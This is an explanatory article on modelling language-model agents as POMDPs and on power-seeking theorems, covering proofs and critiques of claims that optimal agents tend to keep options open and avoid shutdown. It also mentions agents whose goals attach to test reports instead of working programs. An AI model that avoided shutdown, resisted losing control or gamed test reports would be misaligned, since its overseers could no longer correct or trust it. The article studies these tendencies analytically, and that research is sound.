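# Partial observability and POMDP models of language-model agents

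## States, observations and beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a world whose true state it cannot see directly. Each action may change that state, and the agent receives only observations, often noisy, that depend on it. The model came out of operations research in the 1960s and 1970s. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it into artificial intelligence, using the example of a robot that has a map of an office building but cannot always tell one corridor from another.

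Researchers now also use POMDPs to model language-model agents. In these systems, a language model, which is a neural network trained on text, acts repeatedly through tools or commands and reads the results as text. An agent tidying a server, for example, sees only a file listing, a few error messages and whatever the last command printed, rather than the whole server.

According to several theorems relevant to AI safety, capable agents tend to keep their options open, roughly because they can reach more goals from a position with many options. The best-known of these theorems describe an agent that sees the whole state of a small, finite world and acts optimally in it. Whether such results hold when the state is hidden depends on what an agent loses when it cannot see which state it is in, and a small example is enough to measure this loss.

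### Choosing when the state is visible

A POMDP extends a simpler model, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. It is called "Markov" because the next state and the reward are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. An agent in an MDP may be very unsure what its actions will do, but it always knows the current state.

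Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a directory. The directory is either a scratch copy that nobody needs or live data, with equal probability. The reward is +1 for deleting a scratch copy, −10 for deleting live data, and 0 for stopping without deleting. The agent can also check the directory, which gives a reward of −0.1 and changes nothing on the disk. Deleting or stopping ends the run.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and in an MDP it can be as simple as a table with one action per state. The value of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the rule:

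$$V_\pi(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,V_\pi(s')$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. One can also read it as the chance that the run continues after each step. The directory run lasts only a few steps, so $\gamma$ is 1 there. An optimal policy has the highest value attainable, and that value satisfies the Bellman equation, which picks the best action at every state on the assumption that the agent goes on choosing well afterwards:

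$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s') \Big]$$

With discounting and no fixed end, a single table that gives an action for each state is optimal from every starting state. If the agent in the directory problem could see the state, its table would have two entries: delete scratch, and leave live data alone. This policy is worth 1 for scratch and 0 for live data, or 0.5 on average, and the agent would never run a check.

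### What changes when the state is hidden

A POMDP keeps all of this and adds a set of observations $\Omega$ and an observation function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ leads to state $s'$. It also needs a probability distribution over starting states, which the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* includes in its definition (section *Partially Observable Decision Processes*). An MDP is the special case in which the observation is always the state itself.

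In the directory problem, the starting distribution gives scratch and live equal probability. A check returns either "looks like scratch" (the favourable result) or "looks live", and is correct 85% of the time for both kinds of directory. By assumption, its errors are independent from one check to the next.

The agent knows the reward for every action in every state, but as Krishnamurthy (2015) points out in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, it does not know which state it is in and therefore does not know what reward it has just received. Other authors let the agent observe its reward, which gives it another clue to the state. The result of the directory example is the same either way, because a check has a reward of −0.1 in both states and a deletion ends the run.

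An agent that cannot see the state must choose actions based on its history, the sequence of actions it has taken and observations it has received. Its policy therefore maps histories to actions. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) treats this as the general form of a policy, which reduces to a table with one action per state when the state is visible and rewards add up over time.

The latest observation does not carry as much information about future rewards and observations as the whole history does, as *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) explains. A robot that reacts only to its latest observation makes the same move in every corridor that looks the same. In the directory problem, a second favourable check prints exactly the same text as the first, but the agent should check again after the first and delete after the second.

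### The Bayes update

Histories get longer with every step, which makes them awkward to plan with. The usual remedy is the belief state, a probability distribution over hidden states given the history. Write $b(s)$ for the probability that the current belief assigns to state $s$. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief is

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

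The sum in the numerator is the probability of each state after the action, predicted from the old belief. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely and less to the others. Dividing by the denominator, the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

A check does not change the directory, so updating the belief only requires reweighting. After one result that favours scratch, the probability of scratch is 0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85. After a second, it is 0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97.

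When actions can change the state, the belief update also has to sum over the states the agent might have come from. Kaelbling and colleagues use a corridor of four cells with the goal in the third. The agent starts in one of the other three cells with equal probability, and those three look identical. A move east succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise goes west, and a move into a wall leaves the agent in place. If the agent moves east and does not see the goal, its belief over the four cells, from west to east, becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After another move east, again without seeing the goal, it is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. Because not seeing the goal is also evidence, the agent is now most probably in the fourth cell, having started past the goal.

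Deleting the directory at belief $b$ has an expected value of $b - 10(1-b)$, or $11b - 10$, which is positive only when $b$ exceeds 10/11, about 0.91. After one favourable check the belief is only 0.85, and deletion loses 0.65 on average. An agent that treated the most probable state as certain would take the directory to be scratch and delete it, so the belief has to include how probable each state is, as well as which is most likely.

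### Why the belief can replace the history

A belief replaces a long history with a few numbers, losing only detail that an optimal agent could not use. Statisticians would call the belief a sufficient statistic for the history. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) credits the result to Åström, in 1965.

The argument works backwards from the last step, where only the immediate reward is left. Its expected value is $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$, which depends on the history only through $b$. Krishnamurthy derives this by averaging first over hidden states given the history and then over histories. With more steps to go, the agent also needs to know how likely each next observation is and what it will believe after seeing it. The current belief and the action determine the probability of each observation, and the Bayes update computes the next belief from the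 current belief, the action and the observation. So if the belief determines the best attainable value with $t-1$ steps left, it also determines it with $t$ steps left. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore have the same prospects from then on.

In the directory problem, one favourable check and one unfavourable check, in either order, bring the belief back to 0.5. An agent that remembers the order knows no more about the directory than one that doesn't.

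An agent can also use summaries of the history other than the belief. Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, requires any substitute to give the same probabilities as the full history for the current state and for the next observation after any action. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) instead requires that a summary be enough to evaluate expected performance and to predict its own next value, and notes that some models allow summaries simpler than the belief. The directory problem is one such model, because the number of favourable results minus the number of unfavourable ones determines the belief exactly. The agent could therefore store that single whole number in place of the belief with no loss.

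Whether a belief over the current state is sufficient also depends on the model. Hauskrecht mentions problems with delayed observations or actions, where this belief alone is not enough. If the last check described the directory as it was an hour ago, the agent would also need a belief about the past.

### The belief MDP

Since the belief carries everything relevant, one can treat beliefs themselves as states. The result is the belief MDP, a fully observed decision process with the same actions as the original. Its reward is the expected reward under the belief, $\rho(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$. Its transitions follow the Bayes update: from belief $b$, action $a$ leads to the belief $b_{a,o}$ with the probability of observing $o$. The Bellman equation keeps its shape:

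$$V^*(b) = \max_a \Big[ \rho(b,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid a,b)\,V^*(b_{a,o}) \Big]$$

Kaelbling and colleagues note that the reward function can seem to reward the agent for merely believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the agent computes its belief from a correct model of the world, so the belief matches the true frequencies and the expected reward calculated from it is accurate. This answer does not hold without a correct model.

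Suppose the agent may run at most two checks. The belief MDP then has only a handful of reachable states:

| Results so far | Belief in scratch | Worth of deleting now | Best action | Worth of the best plan from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −4.50 | Check | 0.10 |
| One favourable | 0.85 | −0.65 | Check again | 0.40 |
| One unfavourable | 0.15 | −8.35 | Stop | 0 |
| Two favourable | 0.97 | 0.67 | Delete | 0.67 |
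| One of each | 0.50 | −4.50 | Stop | 0 |

The best plan is to check, stop if the result is unfavourable, check again if it is favourable, and delete only after two favourable results. Its expected value at the start is about 0.10. No result of a single check justifies deletion, so the first check is worth making only because it can lead to a second. The model treats gathering information like any other action, and a check is worth making only because of the beliefs it leads to.

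The optimal value of the belief MDP equals the optimal value of the original POMDP. *From Coalgebraic Determinization to Belief Construction for Partial Observability* (Kori and Watanabe, 2026) derives this equivalence from a more general theorem and illustrates it with a toy problem. The first action gives a reward of 1 and leads with equal probability to one of two states that look the same to the agent. In one state action *a* gives 1, in the other action *b* gives 2, and the wrong action gives nothing. The best plan is to choose *b* without knowing the state, for an expected total reward of 2, which is also the optimal value of the belief MDP. If the agent could tell the two states apart, its expected total would be 2.5.

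A belief MDP is "fully observed" only in the sense that the agent can always work out its own belief. The construction does not recover the missing information. In the directory problem, the gap between having the state visible (0.5) and having it hidden (0.10) is 0.40. On average, checks account for 0.15 of this gap, and leaving scratch copies in place after a false alarm accounts for about 0.14. The remaining 0.11 is the expected damage from deleting live data, which still happens in about 1.1% of runs under the best available plan.

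If an agent plans optimally, having more information never makes its policy worse. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives a short proof. An agent with more information can still follow any policy open to an agent with less, so its best policy is at least as good.

Any complete plan has one value if the directory is scratch and another if it is live. These are about 0.54 and −0.34 for the two-check plan. At intermediate beliefs, the plan's value is the weighted average of the two, so plotting it against the belief in scratch gives a straight line. The optimal value at each belief is the highest of all such lines, so it forms a convex curve made of straight pieces. In the directory problem, the curve stays at 0 until the belief in scratch reaches about 0.39, because below that the agent does best to stop. It then rises more and more steeply to 1. If the agent could see the state,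 the value would follow the straight line from 0 to 1, and the curve is below that line wherever the agent is uncertain.

The payoffs here are those of a standard test case, the tiger problem, divided by ten. In that problem an agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it, and can accept a penalty to listen, with 85% accuracy. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best long-run plan is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. When they cut the accuracy to 65%, the required lead rose to five. If the cap on checks in the directory problem is lifted, the best plan similarly depends on a lead. The agent should delete once favourable results lead by three and give up as soon as unfavourable ones lead by one. This raises the value from 0.10 to about 0.155, but most of the gap remains at this penalty per check.

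With more than a few states, the number of beliefs to consider is infinite and exact planning becomes very hard.

### True dynamics and inferred ones

So far the agent has had a correct model, knowing that checks are right 85% of the time and that their errors are independent. Suppose instead that the errors are not independent, because both checks read the same misleading label and the second always repeats the first. Two favourable results then justify a belief of only 0.85, and the agent should stop. An agent that still assumes independence does its arithmetic correctly but arrives at 0.97, so it deletes. It destroys live data in 7.5% of runs, and the plan it values at +0.10 is worth about −0.48.

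One response is to build doubt about the model into the problem. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian, 2026) sets out an "ambiguous" POMDP, which replaces the single set of dynamics with a collection of plausible ones and adds a parameter for how pessimistically the agent weighs them. In the directory problem, a fully pessimistic agent would stop at once and take 0 if the collection included repeated errors. That protects the data, but the agent gives up the 0.10 it could have had if the errors were independent.

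The theorems on keeping options open start from a setting very different from partial observability. Their central quantity, POWER, is the best value an agent can attain from a state, averaged over many possible reward functions, which assumes that the agent acts optimally under the true dynamics. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) acknowledges the difficulty with this assumption. It considers a bounded agent that knows the reward function and the discount rate but has not yet learned how its environment works, and notes that many of that agent's policies are far from optimal.

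*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates partial observability in language-model agents with a text game. The agent types "go south" and reads that it is in front of a garden. This text describes only part of the world's state, and the agent acts on its history of such observations. *PABU* (2026), a proposal for making these agents more efficient, models them as having no direct access to their environment's state or dynamics. An agent in that position, sent to delete a directory, has to work out from the same few lines of output what the directory is and how far to trust a favourable check.

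## What was proved for agents that see the whole state

The best-known theorem about keeping options open comes from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, in which Alexander Turner and colleagues study optimal agents in a finite MDP. The agent knows its goal, which is the only thing unknown to someone trying to predict its behaviour.

A case with three outcomes is small enough to check by hand. An agent can stay, which leads to outcome z, or go, which leads to a junction where it freely chooses between x and y. Whichever outcome it reaches lasts for ever. Suppose that only this final outcome matters to the agent, so the extra step through the junction costs nothing. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0:

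| Value of x | Value of y | Value of z | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Go |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Go |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Go |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Go |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay |

The agent goes unless z has the highest value, so four of the six assignments favour going and two favour staying. Only the order of the values matters, so the count is the same for any three distinct numbers. If some values are equal, the agent is sometimes indifferent, but the assignments that favour staying never outnumber those that favour going.

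### The formula for POWER

In full, Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state $s$ as

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

The probability distribution $\mathcal D$ over reward functions represents the range of goals the agent might have. $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the optimal value of $s$ under reward function $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for being in $s$, which the agent collects whatever it does next. The discount weights on the remaining steps add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and the fraction in front cancels that sum. POWER is therefore a reward per step, and it stays bounded as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

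Let $\mathcal D$ give the six assignments equal probability, with no reward at the start or the junction. An agent at z can only collect z's value, so the POWER of z is the average of 10, 5 and 0, which is 5. An agent at the junction can collect the larger of x's and y's values, which is 10 in four assignments and 5 in two, so the junction's POWER is about 8.3.

One action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average. By this definition, going is the power-seeking action, but this result depends on $\mathcal D$. If the only goal in $\mathcal D$ rewarded z and nothing else, z would have more POWER than the junction. A useful theorem therefore has to hold across many distributions.

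It is also not true by definition that optimal agents seek POWER. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one move leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. The move to the state with less POWER is still optimal with probability 2/3, because the other move is a detour for most goals.

### Options as visit distributions

The proof needs a precise idea of an option. Turner and colleagues use the state visit distribution, which records how often a policy $\pi$ takes the agent to each state from a starting state $s$:

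$$\mathbf f^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[\mathbf e_{s_t}]$$

Here $\mathbf e_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state the agent occupies at time $t$ and 0 for every other. Later visits count for less, so with $\gamma=0.9$, the policy of going and choosing x makes 1 discounted visit to the start, 0.9 to the junction and 8.1 to x, while staying makes 1 to the start and 9 to z. A policy's value is the sum of its discounted visits to each state times that state's reward. The agent's options at $s$ are all the visit distributions its policies can produce from there, and $V^*$ is the highest value among them.

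Ten actions that all lead to the same place therefore add only one option. The proof can also ignore any visit distribution that no reward function makes uniquely best. For example, an agent that could alternate between x and y forever would always do at least as well by staying at whichever it valued more.

The symmetry condition requires the larger option set to contain a copy of the smaller one. This means that some relabelling, which swaps states in pairs and leaves the rest alone, turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger set. Going never leads to z, so it does not include the option of staying itself, but swapping x and z turns "end at z" into "end at x", which going allows.

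With discounting, the timing has to match too, and relabelling cannot turn 9 visits to z into 8.1 visits to x. This mismatch can change the agent's choice. For example, at $\gamma=0.4$, an agent that values x at 10 and z at 5 does better to stay. Adding a corridor in front of z, so that both routes take two steps, restores an exact copy at every discount rate. Turner and colleagues also prove a theorem for agents that maximise their long-run average reward, based on comparing only the places where an agent can end up. The three-outcome case meets its conditions without the added corridor.

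The average-reward theorem is also the one that applies to shutdown, which is usually modeled as a single state that the agent can never leave. If the agent could settle in other states instead, ending up somewhere other than shutdown is optimal under most reshufflings of any reward function. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game *Pac-Man*, keeping its dynamics but not its scoring. Moving into a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while moving in the other directions leaves thousands of possible endings open.

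### The counting proof

An orbit is the set of all reward functions made by moving the same values between states. The six assignments in the table are one orbit over the three outcomes. The theorem holds if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour the larger option set as favour the smaller one.

Write $A(R)$ for the best value in the smaller set under reward function $R$, and $B(R)$ for the best value in the larger set. Let $\phi$ be the swap that copies the smaller set into the larger one, and $\phi R$ the reward function after the swap. Because of the copy, $A(R)\le B(\phi R)$ for every $R$. Now take any $R$ that favours the smaller set, so that $B(R)<A(R)$. Then

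$$A(\phi R)\le B(\phi\phi R)=B(R)<A(R)\le B(\phi R)$$

The equality holds because swapping twice restores the original. The two ends of the chain show that $\phi R$ favours the larger set. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each reward function that favours the smaller set can be matched with its own reward function that favours the larger one.

In the example, each triple gives a goal's values for x, y and z, in that order. Two goals favour staying, (10, 0, 5) and (10, 5, 0). Swapping the values of x and z pairs them with (5, 0, 10) and (0, 5, 10), which favour going. This pairing proves only that at least as many goals favour going as favour staying. Swapping the values of y and z in those two partners gives (5, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 5), which also favour going, so four goals favour going and two favour staying.

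The same chain works when $A$ and $B$ are averages over a distribution of goals. Turner and colleagues use this to show that states with more options have at least as much POWER as states with fewer, for most reshufflings of any bounded distribution.

### What each assumption does

If the set of states is finite, every orbit is finite, so "most" of an orbit has a clear meaning. Finiteness also ensures that a best option exists.

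When rewards depend only on states, a policy's value depends only on where the agent spends its time, so swapping rewards has the same effect as relabelling states. This may not hold if an action has its own reward. For example, if going carried a fixed penalty of 20, staying would be best under all six arrangements of the values of x, y and z.

The symmetries that supply the swap $\phi$ can be fragile. If each exit from the junction failed 1% of the time and left the agent in a fourth state, no relabelling could turn the certainty of z into anything available at the junction, although the agent's prospects would hardly have changed. Turner and colleagues list such irregular randomness as a problem for later work.

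Inferring which option an agent takes from the options that exist requires assuming that the agent acts optimally under the true dynamics. Someone buying a lottery ticket has a policy available that picks the winning number, but it would be odd to say they have the power to win. The appendix that raises this problem gives an example with five final outcomes. One branch leads easily to two of them. The other leads to three, but two of those each require one particular action out of an enormous number. An optimal agent has more POWER on the branch with three outcomes, while an agent still learning the environment can do more on the branch with two. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the POWER of the starting state is 5/6 for an agent that knows everything, 3/4 for one that has not found the two rare actions, and 1/2 for one that acts at random.

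The agent can use these options because it sees the whole state. The policies in the proof are tables with one action per state, so they assume the agent can tell any two states apart. At the junction, an agent that values x most must know which exit leads to x. If a hidden variable decided this, a table could still list the right exit for each case, but the agent would not know which entry to follow. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to extend to partially observable environments, but they do not prove it.

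### Counting goals and predicting agents

The theorem establishes that, for every reward function, at least as many of its variants favour the larger option set as favour the smaller one. This does not imply that a real agent will probably choose the larger set, because counting gives every variant equal weight. Turner and colleagues point out in a footnote that some variants may be likelier than others in practice. Developers choose rewards deliberately, and if training gave z the highest value in nine agents out of ten, those nine would stay, even though the count of variants would still be four to two in favour of leaving.

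A probability claim requires a further assumption about how likely each goal is. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) makes this assumption explicit by defining a "random agent", which is equally likely to have any given assignment of utilities to outcomes or any reshuffling of those utilities among the outcomes. No region of possible assignments has zero probability, and the agent is almost surely not indifferent between all outcomes. In the three-outcome case, leaving ties aside, such an agent would choose to go with probability 2/3.

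Even for a random agent, having a copy plus something extra may give no advantage. In an example from Tarsney, one action leads to three outcomes with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The other action lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, with probabilities (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The first of these is a copy of the fixed lottery with the first two outcomes swapped, and the second is extra. But the agent prefers the choice exactly when it values the second outcome above the first, which has probability 1/2. The extra lottery helps only agents that would have taken that action without it.

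Tarsney proves a stronger result for cases where one position offers all the lotteries available from another, without any relabelling, plus some more. A random agent is then strictly more likely to choose the position with more lotteries. Survival is roughly such a case, because an agent that survives could do nothing and get about the same results as if it had been destroyed. If the additional lotteries extend the range in every direction, the agent chooses that position with probability 1 and will accept some risk to reach it. But most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, and Tarsney concludes that no notion of power that works for nearly all goals can rank every pair of options.

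### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks whether the theorem supports the argument that AI agents might permanently disempower humanity. That argument depends on agents being likely to pursue power to a catastrophic degree, but the theorem is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Similarly, a person can have many uses for money without robbing a bank to get it. Turner and colleagues offer only a conjecture to connect the two, that optimal agents with a discount factor near 1 tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow for the possibility that disempowering humans could instead reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to deal with.

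In the best available reply on this point, Tarsney defends only the claim that power is useful for most goals. He was responding to Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He treats as separate questions whether developers can reliably train out the tendency to seek power and whether a superhuman agent that valued power would be catastrophic.

A second objection concerns how a modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. With enough such states, most variants of any goal favour entering Dreamland. The same thing happens in the three-outcome case. If staying led to a free choice among three outcomes instead of to z, 72 of the 120 ways to assign five distinct values would favour staying. Either developers have an easy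 remedy for shutdown avoidance, or a sensible agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much alike, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what it would do.

This is a serious problem for an argument that counts relabelled copies, but less serious for one based on actual inclusion. If an agent outside Dreamland can do everything it could do inside, and more, then its options include Dreamland's however finely one divides them. For shutdown, the reply depends on whether a surviving agent can reproduce the result of being shut down. Tarsney admits that assuming it can takes some idealisation. An agent that sits idle after being told to shut down has still disobeyed, so the two outcomes differ if its goals give weight to obedience.

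Thorstad also objects that reshuffling an agent's goals is poor evidence of how an actual agent will behave. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those values swapped is possible, but he could not easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do to her does not make him more likely to be a criminal. By the same reasoning, if an agent has learned something about morality, its preference for shutdown over harming people is not just luck.

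Tarsney's version avoids the appeal to luck, because his reshuffling represents an observer's ignorance of the agent's goals. But an observer who knows how developers trained the agent is no longer ignorant in that way, and must replace the assumption of symmetry with evidence about training. One piece of Thorstad's evidence is that GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what an agent would do while pursuing a task with tools.

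### Goals compatible with training

One way to account for training in the theorem is to count only the goals that are consistent with the agent's training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions under which the trained agent's actions were optimal in every state it visited during training. They assume that the agent learns one of these at random. In their example, the video game *CoinRun*, the coin is always at the end of the level during training. The agent's behaviour is therefore consistent with both wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end, and these goals lead to different behaviour only when someone moves the coin.

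The theorem places the agent in a new state where it can shut down or carry on. Shutting down leads to a state that gives its reward only once, while carrying on gives access to states that the agent can revisit forever. None of these states appeared in training, so swapping their rewards does not affect how well the goal fits the training data.

If rewards are non-negative and the discount factor is high enough, shutting down is optimal only when the shutdown state's single reward is larger than the reward for any state the agent could keep revisiting. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward for one of those states lets the agent collect the larger reward repeatedly, so carrying on becomes better. If $n$ states can be swapped this way, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ swapped versions that favour carrying on, so at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals avoid shutdown. This lower bound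 is 2/3 for two such states, as in the three-outcome case, and 90% for nine.

This answers part of Thorstad's complaint, since training now rules out some goals. But the random draw from the remaining goals still treats them as equally likely where training has not distinguished between them. The result also requires that the agent never met the shutdown state in training and cannot return from the new state to any state it saw in training. The theorem therefore does not cover an agent trained to accept that shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar call for work that relaxes their assumptions and tests how likely those assumptions are to hold.

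Krakovna and Kramar keep the assumption that the agent sees the whole state. Their environment is a finite MDP with no observation function, and the agent chooses its action according to the state it is in. The new state is new only in that training never reached it, and the agent still recognises it and plans optimally through a region it has never visited. Their counting step comes from a more general result in Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which relies on retargetability, meaning that a change of parameters can redirect an agent's choices, rather than on optimality. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that the real world is not fully observable.

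## Proofs that do not need a visible state

Whether an agent can see the state affects which options it has, but the counting proof takes those options as given. The proof only compares lists of numbers weighted by rewards, so Turner argued in 2021 that the theorems were never really about MDPs. The numbers could also be the probabilities of final outcomes in a world whose state the agent cannot see.

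### Outcome lotteries

An outcome lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes that some policy brings about. If $x_o$ is the probability of outcome $o$, and $u_o$ is its utility, meaning how much it is worth under the agent's goal, then the lottery's expected utility is

$$\mathbf x^\top\mathbf u=\sum_o x_o u_o$$

Turner's argument requires only an agent that maximises this sum over a finite set of lotteries. If the lotteries available after one action contain a relabelled copy of those available after another, the chain of inequalities in the counting proof still holds.

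A POMDP with finitely many actions, observations and steps provides such a set. Only finitely many rules map its histories to actions, and each rule determines the probability of every outcome, given the starting distribution and the dynamics. The theorem therefore covers agents that cannot see the state. But hiding the state also changes which lotteries are available, so the copy may no longer exist.

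In the three-outcome case, suppose a hidden coin flip decides which exit from the junction leads to x and which to y, and a sign gives the right answer 85% of the time. The agent can no longer guarantee x or y, and the best it can do for x is a lottery with an 85% chance of x and a 15% chance of y. No relabelling turns a certain z into that lottery, so the theorem does not apply, and its conclusion can also fail. With the values 10, 9 and 0, the agent stays whenever z is worth 10 or 9, because following the sign is then worth at most 8.5. Staying is therefore better in four of the six ways of assigning these values to the outcomes. With the values 10, 5 and 0, going is still better in four of the six.

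This argument concerns the lotteries the agent bases its choice on, which may differ from the ones it would actually produce. If an agent wrongly expects a shutdown command to do nothing, this argument gives it no reason to avoid the command.

### Four pixels and three steps

Turner uses the example of an agent that watches a screen and flips one pixel at each step. A small version has four white pixels and three steps. If the agent flips pixel 1 first, the screen freezes and the agent's later actions have no effect. If it flips any other pixel first, it keeps control of the screen.

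Suppose the agent's goal assigns a utility to each observation history, meaning each complete sequence of screens. Flipping pixel 1 freezes the screen, so it leads to only one history. Flipping pixel 2 leaves two more flips with four choices each, so it leads to 16. If a goal favours freezing the screen, swapping the utility of the frozen history with that of any of the 16 others produces a goal that favours pixel 2. At least 16/17 of the variants of any goal therefore favour pixel 2 or are indifferent. With 50 steps instead of three, pixel 2 leads to $4^{49}$ histories, or about $3\times10^{29}$.

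This also works if the agent keeps some control. If flipping pixel 1 left it able to flip only pixels 1 and 2 afterwards, that branch would have four histories. The branch that starts by flipping pixel 2 has 16 histories, which contain four separate copies of that set of four, so at least 4/5 of variants would weakly prefer flipping pixel 2.

The tendency is weaker if only the final state matters. Here the state is the picture on the screen and whether the agent still has control. After flipping pixel 2, the agent can end in only seven different states, because flipping two pixels in either order gives the same picture and flipping one pixel twice undoes the change. The guaranteed share falls to 7/8. The difference grows with the length of the run, because each extra step multiplies the number of histories by four, while a four-pixel screen can show at most 16 pictures.

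If goals can depend on the agent's actions as well as the screens, equal numbers of goals favour each branch. An agent facing a frozen screen can still choose which pixel to try to flip, so its two remaining choices produce 16 different action-observation histories, the same number as in the other branch. Swapping the two sets of histories turns every goal that favours one branch into a goal that favours the other.

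| What the goal depends on | Possibilities after losing control | Possibilities after keeping control | Share of variants sure to weakly prefer keeping control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence of screens | 1 | 16 | at least 16/17 |
| Final state | 1 | 7 | at least 7/8 |
| Sequence of actions and screens | 16 | 16 | at least 1/2, and the same for losing it |

Turner concluded that optimal behaviour for goals of the last kind would tend to look like "random twitching". His argument covers deterministic worlds, and he expected much the same in stochastic ones but did not prove it.

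### What a language-model agent's goal depends on

A language-model agent's context, the text it can read when it chooses its next action, usually includes its own commands and their output. If each observation repeats the previous action, any goal about actions and observations can be restated as a goal about observations alone. When an agent rereads its own commands, a goal about what it reads can therefore depend on what it did, and the 16/17 guarantee no longer holds.

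A context can record an action that the agent's goal does not depend on. For example, a user who wants a directory deleted probably does not mind which command deletes it.

Suppose an administrator revokes an agent's permission to change anything on a server, so that every command returns the same error message. The agent can still type anything, so the number of possible transcripts is unchanged. If the administrator kills the agent's process instead, the transcript stops there. In the pixel example, ending the run after the first flip would leave one transcript against 16 and restore the 16/17 guarantee, even for goals about actions. The tendency disappears only for an agent that can keep writing after its actions stop having any effect.

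One can argue that the goal is about the world, since most instructions describe a result, such as a tidy disk or a working program, and developers can inspect that result directly when they score a run. But it is hard to decide what counts as a different state. If the server logs every command, including failed ones, each sequence of commands leaves a different disk behind. Goals that can depend on every detail of that disk then behave like goals about transcripts. Turner noted something similar for worlds with reversible dynamics, where the present state preserves a full record of the past. In such a world, the tendency disappears if the agent sees everything, but reversibility is not enough to remove it if the agent sees only part.

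An agent's goal could instead concern the text it reads, since that text is its only evidence of success. Automatic scoring often relies on the same text, such as a test report, so training could attach the goal to the report rather than to the program. An agent with a command line can print almost anything to its own screen. If its goal concerns that text, keeping the command line preserves a huge number of options, even if the agent can change little else. But the pixel count includes goals that give every sequence of screens a different utility. A goal of seeing "all tests passed" values vast numbers of sequences equally, and most ways of reshuffling its utilities among sequences produce goals that nobody would train.

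We consider the whole transcript because developers also care about conduct. Ratings of complete conversations and rules against running certain commands both depend on what the agent did. Considering whole transcripts still does not make an agent indifferent to losing control. A goal about the final state of a disk can be written as a goal about transcripts that depends on very little of their content, and an agent with that goal has the same reason to keep its access. The count comes out equal because it includes all the goals that reward arbitrary patterns of keystrokes.

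The most plausible goal for an agent carrying out a user's task is probably to achieve a result in the world within some limits on how it does so. None of the three counts describes this mixed goal, and the answer would depend on the weight given to the limits.

### Retargetability

The pixel argument still assumes an agent that maximises expected utility. Turner and Tadepalli replace this assumption with a condition on how choices respond to a parameter $\theta$. The parameter can be a utility function, the reward function used in training, or simply a number. Let $f(A\mid\theta)$ be the probability that the agent ends up with an outcome in set $A$, and $f(B\mid\theta)$ the same for set $B$. The agent's way of choosing is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ in $n$ ways if there are $n$ rearrangements $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ that meet three conditions:

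1. Whenever $\theta$ makes $A$ more likely than $B$, each rearranged parameter $\phi_i\cdot\theta$ makes $B$ more likely than $A$.
2. Every rearranged parameter is one that the model allows.
3. Two different rearrangements never produce the same parameter, even when they start from different parameters that favour $A$.

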